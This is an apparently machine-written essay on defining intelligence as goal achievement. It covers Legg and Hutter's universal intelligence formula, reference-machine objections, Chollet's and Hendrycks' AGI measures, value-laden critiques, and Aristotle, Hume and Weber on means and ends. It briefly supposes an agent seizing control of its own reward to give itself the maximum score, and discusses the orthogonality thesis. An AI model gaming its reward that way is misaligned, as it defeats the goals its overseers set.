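# Defining intelligence as achieving goals, and what the definition leaves out of human and ethical life

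## What it means to define intelligence as achieving goals

Many researchers in artificial intelligence use a working definition in which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals, whatever the goals are. An agent is anything that perceives and acts, so a person, a dog and a program can all qualify. This definition underlies formal measures of machine ability and much of the argument about whether machines might one day surpass people. Some philosophers, psychologists, theologians and AI researchers criticize it because they think it leaves out a good part of what intelligence is in a human life.

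### The wordings

McCarthy (2007), the computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence, gave a much-quoted definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". It appears in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, a question-and-answer page for lay readers, where he added that people, many animals and some machines have intelligence in varying kinds and degrees. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence", had defined intelligence a year earlier in *The Hidden Pattern* as achieving complex goals in complex environments.

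Legg and Hutter (2007) wrote the definition that later writers cite most. *Universal Intelligence* describes intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then turns that description into a formula. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the motives of very capable machines and used "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". The physicist Max Tegmark defined it in *Life 3.0* (2017) as the ability to accomplish complex goals. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell called machines intelligent "to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives".

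These definitions differ slightly. McCarthy's word "computational" presumably excludes muscle and money, which also help people to get what they want. Legg and Hutter's definition doesn't exclude them. Facing the Intelligence Explosion's *Playing Taboo with Intelligence*, which defends their approach, illustrates the problem with a gift of ten billion dollars from Bill Gates. The recipient can now achieve far more goals in far more environments, but is no more intelligent. The essay therefore proposes dividing an agent's success by the resources it used. Legg and Hutter choose not to include efficiency in their definition, though they agree that it matters for anyone designing a machine.

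### One yardstick for people, animals and machines

These writers all wanted a way to compare very different things. Legg and Hutter explain why this is difficult. An IQ score ranks a person against other people, which is little use for machines when some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Tests of memory and arithmetic, once a mark of a good mind, are trivial for a computer. Rats learn some relationships much more easily by smell than through their other senses, so a tester who thinks in pictures will underrate them. If testers count offspring instead, they may have to rank bacteria highest. The Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's, rewards a machine for faking slow arithmetic and typing errors. Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that would cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies, and that would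 favour no particular senses or hardware.

McCarthy had much the same aim. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2012), he disagreed with his interviewer about the word "imitate". He thought that if intelligence is the ability to do certain things, it makes no difference whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism does them. Tegmark gave a blunter reason on Ask A Biologist, an Arizona State University podcast, saying that he hates "carbon chauvinism", the attitude that nothing can be smart unless it is made of cells or carbon atoms.

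The definition leaves out consciousness for the same reason. Legg and Hutter do not deny that consciousness exists, but they say it concerns them only so far as it measurably affects performance. They say the same of emotion and free will.

McCarthy did not think the job of defining intelligence was finished. He asked whether there is a solid definition that doesn't depend on human intelligence and answered "Not yet", because nobody could say in general which computational procedures should be called intelligent. Russell also has doubts. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* traces the definition to the 1940s and 1950s, when some researchers tried to emulate human thinking but the economists' idea of rational action prevailed. He finds that idea reasonable as an account of people, but thinks it was a mistake to apply it to machines, whose objectives come from their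 designers.

### What psychologists say instead

Legg and Hutter present their definition of intelligence as drawn from psychology. They looked for common features in ten definitions, nearly all by psychologists, and found an individual dealing with an environment, some notion of success, and enough novelty that the individual has to learn. They reasoned that success implies a goal, so they included goals in their definition.

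Robert Sternberg is the only one of Legg and Hutter's ten sources to use the word "goals". He describes intelligence as skill in achieving whatever you want in life "within your sociocultural context". The others refer to adapting, learning, solving new problems or profiting by experience. Alfred Binet, who designed the first modern intelligence test, put judgement at the centre, "otherwise called good sense". Legg and Hutter's final definition mentions neither judgement nor sociocultural context. They would say that nothing is missing. When they discuss another psychologist who ties intelligence to a particular culture, they remark that culture is part of the agent's environment.

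"Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a 1994 statement signed by 52 experts, is the usual reference for a definition that doesn't mention goals. It describes intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Legg and Hutter quote the statement and reply that all of these abilities help an agent achieve goals, so their own definition already includes them. They say that intelligence is the effect of such capacities and does not require any particular set.

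That is a fair reply, but it means that everything on the list counts only where it improves results. The signatories consider comprehending complex ideas part of intelligence itself, whereas Legg and Hutter would give the same score to an agent that did equally well without it.

### Means and ends

Suppose Maria decides to cook dinner for her brother to cheer him up. His happiness is a final goal because she wants it for its own sake. Cooking the dinner and getting to the fish market before it closes are instrumental goals, which she pursues because they help her achieve the final one. Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to goals that one takes as given. Maria shows it when she realises that the oven is too small for two dishes and starts the first one early. A neighbour who wants to ruin the evening out of spite could plan just as well, and by the goal-achievement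 definition he would be just as intelligent.

Bostrom accepts this consequence. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for any that fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that and claims only that the man could be an impeccable planner, and therefore highly intelligent. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it in a more evaluative sense than he intends for "intelligence". His orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, also depends on separating skill from aims.

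Defining intelligence as achieving goals raises the question of what has a goal in the first place. Rich Sutton, a founder of the branch of AI that trains programs by reward, discussed this in a 2016 note on McCarthy's definition, which Matuschak summarises in *Rich Sutton*. Sutton follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett and makes the answer depend on the observer. On this account, a system has a goal when its outcomes are a more useful guide to it than its workings. A householder understands a thermostat best as a thing that aims at a temperature, while a technician who has opened it up does better to think about its mechanism. The account is tidy and suits machines, but it applies the word "goal" to both Maria's wish for her brother and the setting on her thermostat, which is the kind of thing that bothers the critics.

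### The charge

Leslie (2019), in *Raging robots, hapless humans*, reviewed Russell's book for *Nature* and was not kind to it. In the passages that the review digest Book Marks reprints, he complains that Russell reduces intelligence to instrumental rationality and then has to hedge, since instrumental skill plainly does not cover everything that the word does. He also accuses Russell of treating as an engineering problem what is really a dimension of the human condition, one that calls for constant self-criticism. Others object from quite different starting points, among them the Vatican, which rejects a functional view that judges a mind by the tasks it performs. Put together, the critics allege five omissions:

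- Context: whether an act is clever depends on the situation. A surprise party may delight Maria's brother one year and hurt him the next, when he is grieving.
- Meaning: an agent might handle words and symbols successfully without grasping what they are about.
- Purpose: the definition takes goals as given, and is silent on where they come from and which are worth having.
- Emotion: feelings tell people what matters to them, yet no feeling appears in any of the wordings.
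- Relations with other people and with nature: friends, strangers and the living world come in only as means to a goal or as part of the environment.

### What "leaves out" can mean

A critic who says that the definition leaves out emotion, or context, could be making any of several complaints, and they need different evidence.

The complaint may be that the definition misreports usage, because English speakers do not call people intelligent merely for getting what they want. The evidence is mixed. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a commentary on a rival definition by the AI researcher Pei Wang, recommends giving task success a slightly larger role, because that is closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang starts from the opposite intuition. He observes that computers already solve many problems better than any person,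 yet we still feel that they are not intelligent, so he looks at how a system's behaviour changes with experience. The ten-billion-dollar gift supports him at least in showing that getting more done is not enough to be called intelligent.

Another objection is that the definition seems to leave out abilities that achieving goals requires, such as emotional perception. If Maria cannot read her brother's face, for example, she will probably fail to cheer him up. Legg and Hutter reply that any ability that makes a measurable difference to performance is already reflected in the score. They expect this to include creativity and think it may include emotion. The objection therefore has almost no force against the definition in its most abstract form. It can still apply to a test whose environments contain no other people, or to a researcher who assumes that an agent that can plan will also have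 the other abilities.

Some things that matter, such as a woman's love for her brother and whatever makes him worth loving, are not abilities. No experiment on performance could show that a definition of intelligence ought to include them. Someone who defines intelligence as achieving goals can agree that love matters more than cleverness and still leave it out, as a definition of height does. Leaving it out is a problem only for someone who also judges the worth of a life by intelligence.

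Each of the five omissions can take all three forms. Emotion, for example, raises three questions that may have different answers: whether people call the emotionally obtuse unintelligent, whether feeling improves decisions, and whether a life without feeling would lack something even if every decision in it were good.

### Values in the definition

Some philosophers think the definition has a deeper problem than what it leaves out. In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) draw on earlier work by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, among others, to argue that intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling an act cruel, for example, says something about what happened and also condemns it, and "healthy" works in a similar way. In their view, anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour counts as intelligent, and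 in doing so also decides which behaviour is good or desirable. They argue that nobody can make that decision without relying on ethical and political values.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find their best evidence in definitions of artificial general intelligence, which is roughly a machine that matches people at all kinds of tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work", which assumes that other work counts for less. A group at Google DeepMind aimed only to supply a neutral common language for comparing systems, but it excluded physical tasks without explaining why and rejected a competing definition partly because that definition might create safety risks. They do not consider such choices flaws, as long as the people making them acknowledge them.

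They call the core of the goal-achievement definition the "instrumentality thesis", the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. Intelligence could instead include the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing. They think the instrumental definition prepares the way for machines that optimise their designers' goals and cannot question them. This is a prediction about engineering priorities, which they support with an argument but not a study.

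Defenders answer that a technical term may be stipulated, or given a meaning for a particular purpose, as physicists did with "work" and "force". MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013), from a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, asks for a "stipulative, operational definition" and points out that people discussed self-driving cars without waiting for a precise definition of them. Bostrom defends the definition as useful. He says that instrumental skill is the most relevant concept for predicting what a system would do, and that a system that fails every moral standard may still have great influence on the world.

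Both sides can be right, because values may guide the choice of a definition while its application stays a matter of fact. A doctor who sets the threshold for fever at 38 degrees does so out of concern for patients, but the nurse who reads the thermometer makes no value judgement. So the claim that no definition is free of values looks true, but it does not by itself show that defining intelligence as achieving goals is wrong.

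Stipulating a definition protects it from objections about how people use the word, but only if the author is really stipulating. Bostrom is, as his phrase "for our purposes" shows. Legg and Hutter believe that they have found the essence of intelligence in its most general form, so evidence about how people use the word can count against their definition. They also concede in the same paper that disputes over human intelligence are partly disputes about "how we measure and value humans". Because the word has that history, it still implies praise even after an author redefines it.

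*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's later book uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to do most human cognitive tasks, a quantity on a single scale, and means-ends reasoning. If this is right, a reader could accept a claim about means-ends reasoning and then mistakenly apply it to a mind that can do most human cognitive tasks.

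## How goal achievement is turned into a number

To rank two agents by their ability to achieve goals, someone has to decide what a goal is, which goals to test, how much each one matters and how to combine the results. Legg and Hutter settled all of this in one formula, and most of what critics say it leaves out is lost at a particular step in constructing it.

### The agent and its reward

In their model, an environment sends an agent a perception, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. The environment is a rule that does the same for perceptions. How either works inside does not matter, so the agent could be a program or a person pushing buttons.

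Each perception consists of an observation, which is what the agent sees, and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good its situation is. Legg and Hutter chose reward because the other ways of giving an agent a goal were too narrow. Building the goal in would limit each agent to that goal, and explaining it in words would exclude every agent without language. A dog, for example, learns better from treats than from explanations. Every agent in the model therefore has the same formal goal, to collect as much reward as possible, and tasks differ only in what the environment rewards.

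They illustrate this with a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. The guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the money is the reward. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads and two heads each come up a quarter of the time, so the best policy is always to guess one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

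When rewards are added up, the ranking of two agents can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent has about 90 and the explorer has 36. After 1,000 rounds the explorer is ahead, with 936 against about 900. Legg and Hutter did not want to fix a rate at which future reward loses value, so they allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. An environment can still favour early success by giving most of its reward early. An agent's score in one environment, written V, is its expected total reward there.

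### Weighing the environments

Legg and Hutter use "a wide range of environments" to mean every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. They measure the complexity of an environment by K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K because a short program can print it. A random string of the same length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

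The weight of an environment is 2 to the power of minus K, so every extra bit halves it. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program about one millionth. The score of an agent π is the sum, over all environments μ, of weight times expected reward:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should choose the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests already rely on it. A person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. With these weights, an agent that expects simple patterns will do better on average.

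An intelligent agent may still do badly in a particular case. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and points to each in turn, asking "Yes or No?" Each "yes" wins the note, until the thirteenth, when he shoots anyone who says "yes". A dim player who has not noticed the pattern might say "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. The formula improves on the bare definition of intelligence as achieving goals in that it does not reward luck.

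The formula also sensibly ranks IBM's chess computer Deep Blue below a very basic learning program, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue can do nothing else. AIXI, a perfect learner that exists only in theory, gets the top score. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from AIXI, which considers every computable environment that fits its experience and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an exact score for anything else, since no program can compute K in general. A practical test would have to estimate the score from a sample of environments.

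### A toy example

Suppose there are only three environments, and their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long. Their weights are then 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Agent A is excellent in the simplest environment and poor in the others, while Agent B is mediocre in the simplest and good in the others.

| Environment | Weight | Weight on another machine | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
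| Simplest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Most complex | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| **Score with the original weights** | | | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| **Score with the other weights** | | | 0.4875 | 0.40 |

B is more intelligent with the original weights. The other weights come from a computer on which the programs for the middle and most complex environments are each one bit longer. A is more intelligent with these weights, even though both agents behave as before and earn the same rewards.

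The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, because an operation built into one computer may have to be spelled out for another. Legg and Hutter call the chosen computer the reference machine. Switching to a different one changes K by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines. This fixed number of bits hardly matters for a very long string, but K is an exponent in the formula, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand. Legg and Hutter admitted that the choice of machine could change the ranking of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, provided that the reference machine was simple.

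Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove how much the choice of reference machine can change the score. They start with any policy that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". They construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Then they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so that it gets most of the weight. An agent that does anything now loses nearly all its reward, while doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They use a similar method to give AIXI a score close to the minimum, and conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

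Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural choices, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Another idea is to accept only machines that need a short translator to and from an ordinary one, but this leaves open which machine is ordinary. Rigged machines can also have fairly short translators. For example, a machine that makes AIXI stick to a given policy unless its prospects fall below one thousandth of the maximum can run the ordinary machine's programs with at most ten extra bits. The translator in the other direction is longer because it has to contain the policy, but a simple policy such as "do nothing" takes few bits to write down.

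Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves that an agent gets the highest possible score exactly when its behaviour is the best choice for someone whose starting beliefs match the weights. So the formula measures how well an agent suits a particular guess about what the world is like. If one agent does much better than another in almost every environment, it will rank higher under most sensible guesses. If each does better in different environments, as A and B do, their ranking depends on which machine is chosen.

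### What the sum can register

Of the five things critics say the definition omits, the numerical measure accounts for context best. The agent's rule takes the whole history as input, so an agent can throw Maria's brother a surprise party one year and leave him in peace the next, as long as the history includes evidence that he is grieving. Understanding and feeling can also raise the score, but only if they lead to more reward.

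Other people count as part of the environment, but they count for very little. Suppose describing Maria's brother takes only a thousand bits more than describing a coin game, which is surely far too few. An environment that includes him then has a weight smaller by a factor with more than 300 digits. Two agents that differed only in how they treat people would probably get almost identical scores. Because K ignores running time, a short program for the laws of physics might eventually produce a whole world of people, but it would still need extra bits to specify where the agent is in that world and what earns it reward. Legg and Hutter say that much of the human brain specialises in information from the human senses, and they wonder whether a person would even outscore some machine-learning programs.

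The measure handles purpose worst. Suppose one environment rewards the agent when Maria's brother cheers up and another rewards it when he cries. Their programs are the same length, so the two environments have equal weight. An agent that earns 0.8 in both gets twice as much from the pair as an agent that earns 0.8 in the first and refuses on principle to act in the second. The agent that refuses gets the same score as one that earns 0.8 in the first but is incapable of making him cry.

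Leike and Hutter say that a very low score is as hard to achieve as a very high one. An agent as capable as AIXI that used its abilities to avoid reward would get the lowest score. A low score can therefore mean that an agent lacks skill or that it is pursuing something other than reward.

Legg and Hutter considered moving the reward inside the agent. They note that in people it seems to belong there, since the pain of touching something hot is internal. But an agent with complete control over its reward could give itself the maximum all the time, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system between agent and environment, and that they merged it with the environment for convenience. The risk of agents rewarding themselves is a good reason not to let them invent their own scores, but it doesn't cover Maria's decision to drop the party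 because her brother needs a quiet evening. She has reconsidered her aim and could be wrong about it, and the formula has no term for such reasoning about ends.

### Objections that Legg and Hutter answer

Some critics raised specific objections, but when the researchers presented their work at conferences, the most common complaint was that it was obviously false. The second most common was that it was obviously true and everybody already knew it. One of the researchers chased an objector out of the building and down the street to ask for an explanation, but didn't get one.

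The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a huge table. It seems to have no intelligence, yet it could pass the Turing test. Legg and Hutter answer that they do not care how a system works. They consider it highly capable if it succeeds in a very wide range of environments, even if its method is extremely inefficient. Their answer is consistent, although many people would say the intelligence belonged to whoever compiled the table.

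John Searle's Chinese room is a similar thought experiment, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding, like consciousness and emotion, matters to them only so far as it affects performance.

Another objection uses the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which, roughly, no problem-solving method is better than any other when averaged equally over all possible problems. Bruce Edmonds used it to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter point out that their average is not equal, because it gives simple environments more weight. They are right about the theorem, but their answer depends on the weights, which depend on the reference machine.

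They respond to the worry that the real universe may not be computable by arguing that a computer could in principle simulate every law of standard physics. Even if someone discovered a law that no computer could simulate, an agent that could handle every computable environment would probably still manage well, because the world is so close to computable.

### Scoring how fast an agent learns

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet treats skill as the output of intelligence. With enough practice or built-in knowledge, a system can be good at almost anything and still fail when the task changes. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks. His measure accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience to the tasks. Suppose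 Maria's brother can make a decent fish stew after watching her twice, while a cousin who started with the same knowledge needs two hundred attempts to make one as good. Chollet would say the brother is more intelligent.

Legg and Hutter's measure also rewards fast learning, because an agent gets less reward while it is still learning. But the measure doesn't subtract what the agent knew beforehand, so Block's table could do as well as a real learner. Chollet's definition handles the table better, because the table acquires no skill even if it contains every answer.

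Chollet also gives up on one scale for every possible agent. He thinks intelligence always relates to some range of tasks, so he wants to compare general AI with people and give it starting knowledge similar to theirs. This avoids weighing infinitely many environments, but somebody has to choose the range of tasks.

Chollet's own test, ARC, is a set of abstract puzzles that people find easy and that he designed to resist memorisation and brute force. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that such a test may measure only aptitude for that kind of puzzle. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, one speaker doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficient learning, though he accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of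 it.

Chollet's definition, like Legg and Hutter's, sets no conditions on what the aims should be. By this measure, someone who learns to commit fraud in a week is as intelligent as someone who learns nursing in a week, if the two are equally hard to learn. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the definition does not take into account whether a system can set its own goals, or specify whether doing tasks on request is enough.

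### Scoring a profile of abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Tegmark, a co-author, had earlier defined intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals.

"A Definition of AGI", a paper from October 2025, scores AI systems on ten broad abilities, each worth 10% of the total: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by giving people many different tests and seeing which results rise and fall together. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics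 and in reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

A profile like this shows where a system fails, which a single sum hides. It also explicitly includes some social abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues list theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think, as one of five abilities under on-the-spot reasoning, and they put recognising facial expressions under vision. Maria would get credit for reading her brother's face even if it helped her achieve nothing. The list also includes planning, but defines it as devising actions that achieve "a specific goal", so the goal still has to come from somewhere else. The list includes how fast someone can move a mouse pointer, but leaves out managing one's own anger and judging whether an aim is good.

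The list also leaves out many bodily abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) sets out sixteen broad abilities from the psychological theory, including smell, touch and movement. Hendrycks and colleagues drop touch and motor skills because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and moving parts. But that reason seems to apply equally to sight and hearing, which they keep. Smell can involve the mind too, since a cook who can tell by the smell that the onions are about to burn is surely using hers.

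Legg and Hutter had already objected in 2007 to testing machines in this way. Human intelligence tests rely on the assumption that the test taker is not just a collection of special programs for answering test questions, which is safe for people but not for machines. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the problem by specifying abilities instead of a fixed set of questions, so testers can always invent new questions. This makes preparing for the test harder but not impossible.

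The weights are also a problem. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% for speed and zero for storing memories. It still gets nine points out of a hundred for its speed, but he doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that people need to be adequate in all the main abilities, because a severe deficit in one usually impairs the rest. It compares several ways of combining the ten results, some of which lower the total more when one result is very low. The ordinary average of GPT-5's ten results is 57%, but the geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the tenth root, is zero because one of them is zero.

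Work from 2026 has mostly sorted or condensed these proposals. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* reduces the ten abilities to two: reasoning about new problems and using acquired knowledge. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds that ability profiles, like Chollet's definition, leave open whether a system that only does what people ask of it could qualify. It describes this gap as serious because whether a machine has reached AGI may depend on the answer.

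### Choosing tasks and choosing values

All of these measures require somebody to choose tasks and decide how much each one counts. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) builds on the argument that no definition of intelligence is free of values. It counts Legg and Hutter's measure among the proposals that wrongly present political, social and ethical judgements as purely technical.

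Legg and Hutter wrote that the mix of puzzles in a human intelligence test, and the weight of each, reflects culture and values. They hoped to avoid this by including every computable environment and weighting each by the length of its program, since computation does not belong to any culture. They called the result objective and "in no way anthropocentric". The 2015 proof weakens that claim, because the length of a program depends on the programming language chosen.

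The choice of reference machine is arbitrary, but it need not express a value, since nobody prefers one machine to another because of a view about the good life. Values show more clearly in the decisions to count all reward alike, regardless of who suffers for it, and to favour simple environments so strongly that human company gets almost no weight. Legg and Hutter had a reason for both decisions, since they wanted to build powerful and flexible machines. Someone looking for a carer for a sick relative would choose other environments and weight them differently.

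Values are more obvious in the ability profile. Hendrycks and colleagues define general knowledge as what most well-educated people know, or what is "important enough" for most of them to have come across. Their sample questions include who is president of the United States and what the Congress of Vienna was trying to achieve. Both are reasonable, but people writing a test in Lagos or Jakarta would probably choose different questions. Giving all ten abilities the same weight is also a decision, since quick reactions then count as much as reasoning.

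Measuring general ability still requires choosing what "general" means. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things AI researchers have meant by it, including success at many tasks, the capacity to learn any task, success with unfamiliar data and the ability to pursue many different goals. They consider it an ethical question which of these are worth pursuing, and think researchers can avoid the question by leaving the word vague. OpenAI at least answers it by choosing economically valuable work as its criterion, though that choice is contentious. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are also sceptical of ARC, because in practice it has become another leaderboard on which research teams compete for the top score and publicity.

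They discuss keeping AGI as a goal and defining it better, and admit they cannot rule out a definition that avoids these problems. They still prefer a variety of specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. They think AGI appeals mainly because it gives the field one large goal, and that the term encourages hype.

Their argument works well against anyone who claims to have a neutral measure. It is weaker against someone who publishes the tasks and weights and explains their purpose, because readers with other priorities can then recalculate the score. Hendrycks and colleagues publish all ten results, so anyone who thinks memory matters most can look at GPT-5's zero for memory and ignore its overall score of 57%. Nobody can recalculate Legg and Hutter's measure exactly, because its formula has infinitely many weights that no program can compute.

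## Choosing which goals are worth having

When Maria dropped the surprise party because her brother was grieving, she was judging her own goal, which Legg and Hutter's formula does not account for. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether we make such judgements by reason. If we do, a definition that takes every goal as given leaves out part of intelligence. This objection is much weaker if the judgements come from character or feeling instead.

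### Cleverness and practical wisdom

The goal-achievement definition describes what Aristotle called cleverness in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, written around 350 BC. Cleverness is the ability to achieve whatever goal we have set ourselves. He finds it praiseworthy if the goal is noble and "mere smartness" if it is bad. A clever bad man calculates correctly and gets what he aimed at, but it is a great evil for him.

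Practical wisdom requires both cleverness and the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life as a whole. Aristotle's example is Pericles, the Athenian statesman, who could see what was good for himself and for people in general. Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particulars. Someone who knows that light meats are healthy, but not which meats are light, will do a patient less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. Aristotle thinks young people can be good mathematicians but not practically wise, because they have not lived long enough to learn such particulars.

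Aristotle also says that in a craft, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who makes it by accident. A potter who can spoil a pot at will at least knows how to work clay. The reverse is true of practical wisdom, because a person who knowingly lives badly is worse off than one who does so by mistake. And since what is good for a human differs from what is good for a fish, practical wisdom differs between them too. Aristotle credits some animals with practical wisdom, those that show foresight about their own lives, but he would not have tried to rank people, fish and programs on a single scale of it.

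Aristotle claims that nobody can be practically wise without being good. He argues that reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best, and that a bad character distorts that premise. Someone ruined by pleasure or pain, he says, no longer sees what is worth acting for. This contradicts the idea that any degree of skill can go with any aim, at least when the skill is practical wisdom. The claim is less convincing as an observation about people, since some bad people seem to know what a decent person would do and don't care.

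Aristotle also gives the critics less support than they might like. He writes that virtue gives us the right target, while practical wisdom finds the right way to reach it. On its own, that sentence implies that character, which comes largely from upbringing, determines our ends and that reason finds only the means. But elsewhere he calls practical wisdom a "true apprehension" of the end. Scholars still disagree about how to reconcile the two remarks.

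### Reason as a servant

Hume argues in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that reason cannot choose our ends. Reasoning, he says, either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects, and neither moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay a debt or go to market. Knowing that one thing causes another would not move us if we cared about neither. Only passions, by which Hume means desires, aversions and emotions, move us to act, so he concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

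Hume also argues that a belief can be false because it represents something, whereas anger, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall, represents nothing and so cannot conflict with the truth. He concludes that a man does not offend against reason if he would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched, or if he prefers his own lesser good to his greater. By this argument, Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would not offend against reason either.

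Hume still allows for many changes of mind. He accepts that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false belief or leads them to choose means that will not work. In his example, someone longs for a fruit because he thinks it is delicious, and stops longing for it once he is convinced that it isn't. If Maria planned the party because she thought her brother loved surprises, and then found out that he hates them, Hume can explain everything she did next.

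Hume can also explain why it feels as if reason chooses our ends. Some passions, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reasoning. When Maria sits quietly and concludes that her brother matters more than her party, she may only be feeling a steady affection. This is hard to refute by introspection, because on Hume's account a calm passion and reasoning feel the same. But for the same reason, introspection cannot show that her conclusion was a passion. Hume has to rely on his first argument, that only a passion can move us. His opponents deny this because they think that recognising that a child is in pain can by itself move someone to help.

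Hume thought some ends were better than others. He based morality on sentiment, so he could condemn a man who preferred the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger without accusing him of bad reasoning. A follower of Hume can therefore accept the goal-achievement definition of intelligence and add that it leaves out most of what makes a person admirable.

### What the twentieth century feared

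The German sociologist Max Weber introduced the modern terms for the distinction between means and ends. He called action instrumentally rational when a person weighs means, ends and side effects against one another, and value-rational when a person acts for the sake of some value regardless of the chances of success, as a captain does who stays on a sinking ship out of duty. Weber more or less accepted Hume's limit on reason, though less cheerfully than Hume did. In "Science as a Vocation", a lecture from 1917, he argued that people can use science to learn what an end will require and what they will have to sacrifice for it, but not to decide which ultimate values to serve.

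In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Max Horkheimer, a founder of the Frankfurt School of German social critics, treated that limit as the result of a change in Western thought that could have gone otherwise. He argued that people had once understood reason as a source of truths and norms that everyone had to answer to, which he called objective reason. By his own time, they understood it as the individual's ability to match means to ends to satisfy their own desires, which he called subjective reason. In an earlier essay, *End of Reason*, he reviews John Locke's list of what the English word "reason" can mean, which includes clear principles, fair deductions and the final cause, or purpose, of a thing. He remarks that everything on the list except purpose still counts as rational and is as indispensable in modern war as in business. He summarizes what remains as "the optimum adaptation of means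 to ends", which would also serve quite well as a definition of machine intelligence.

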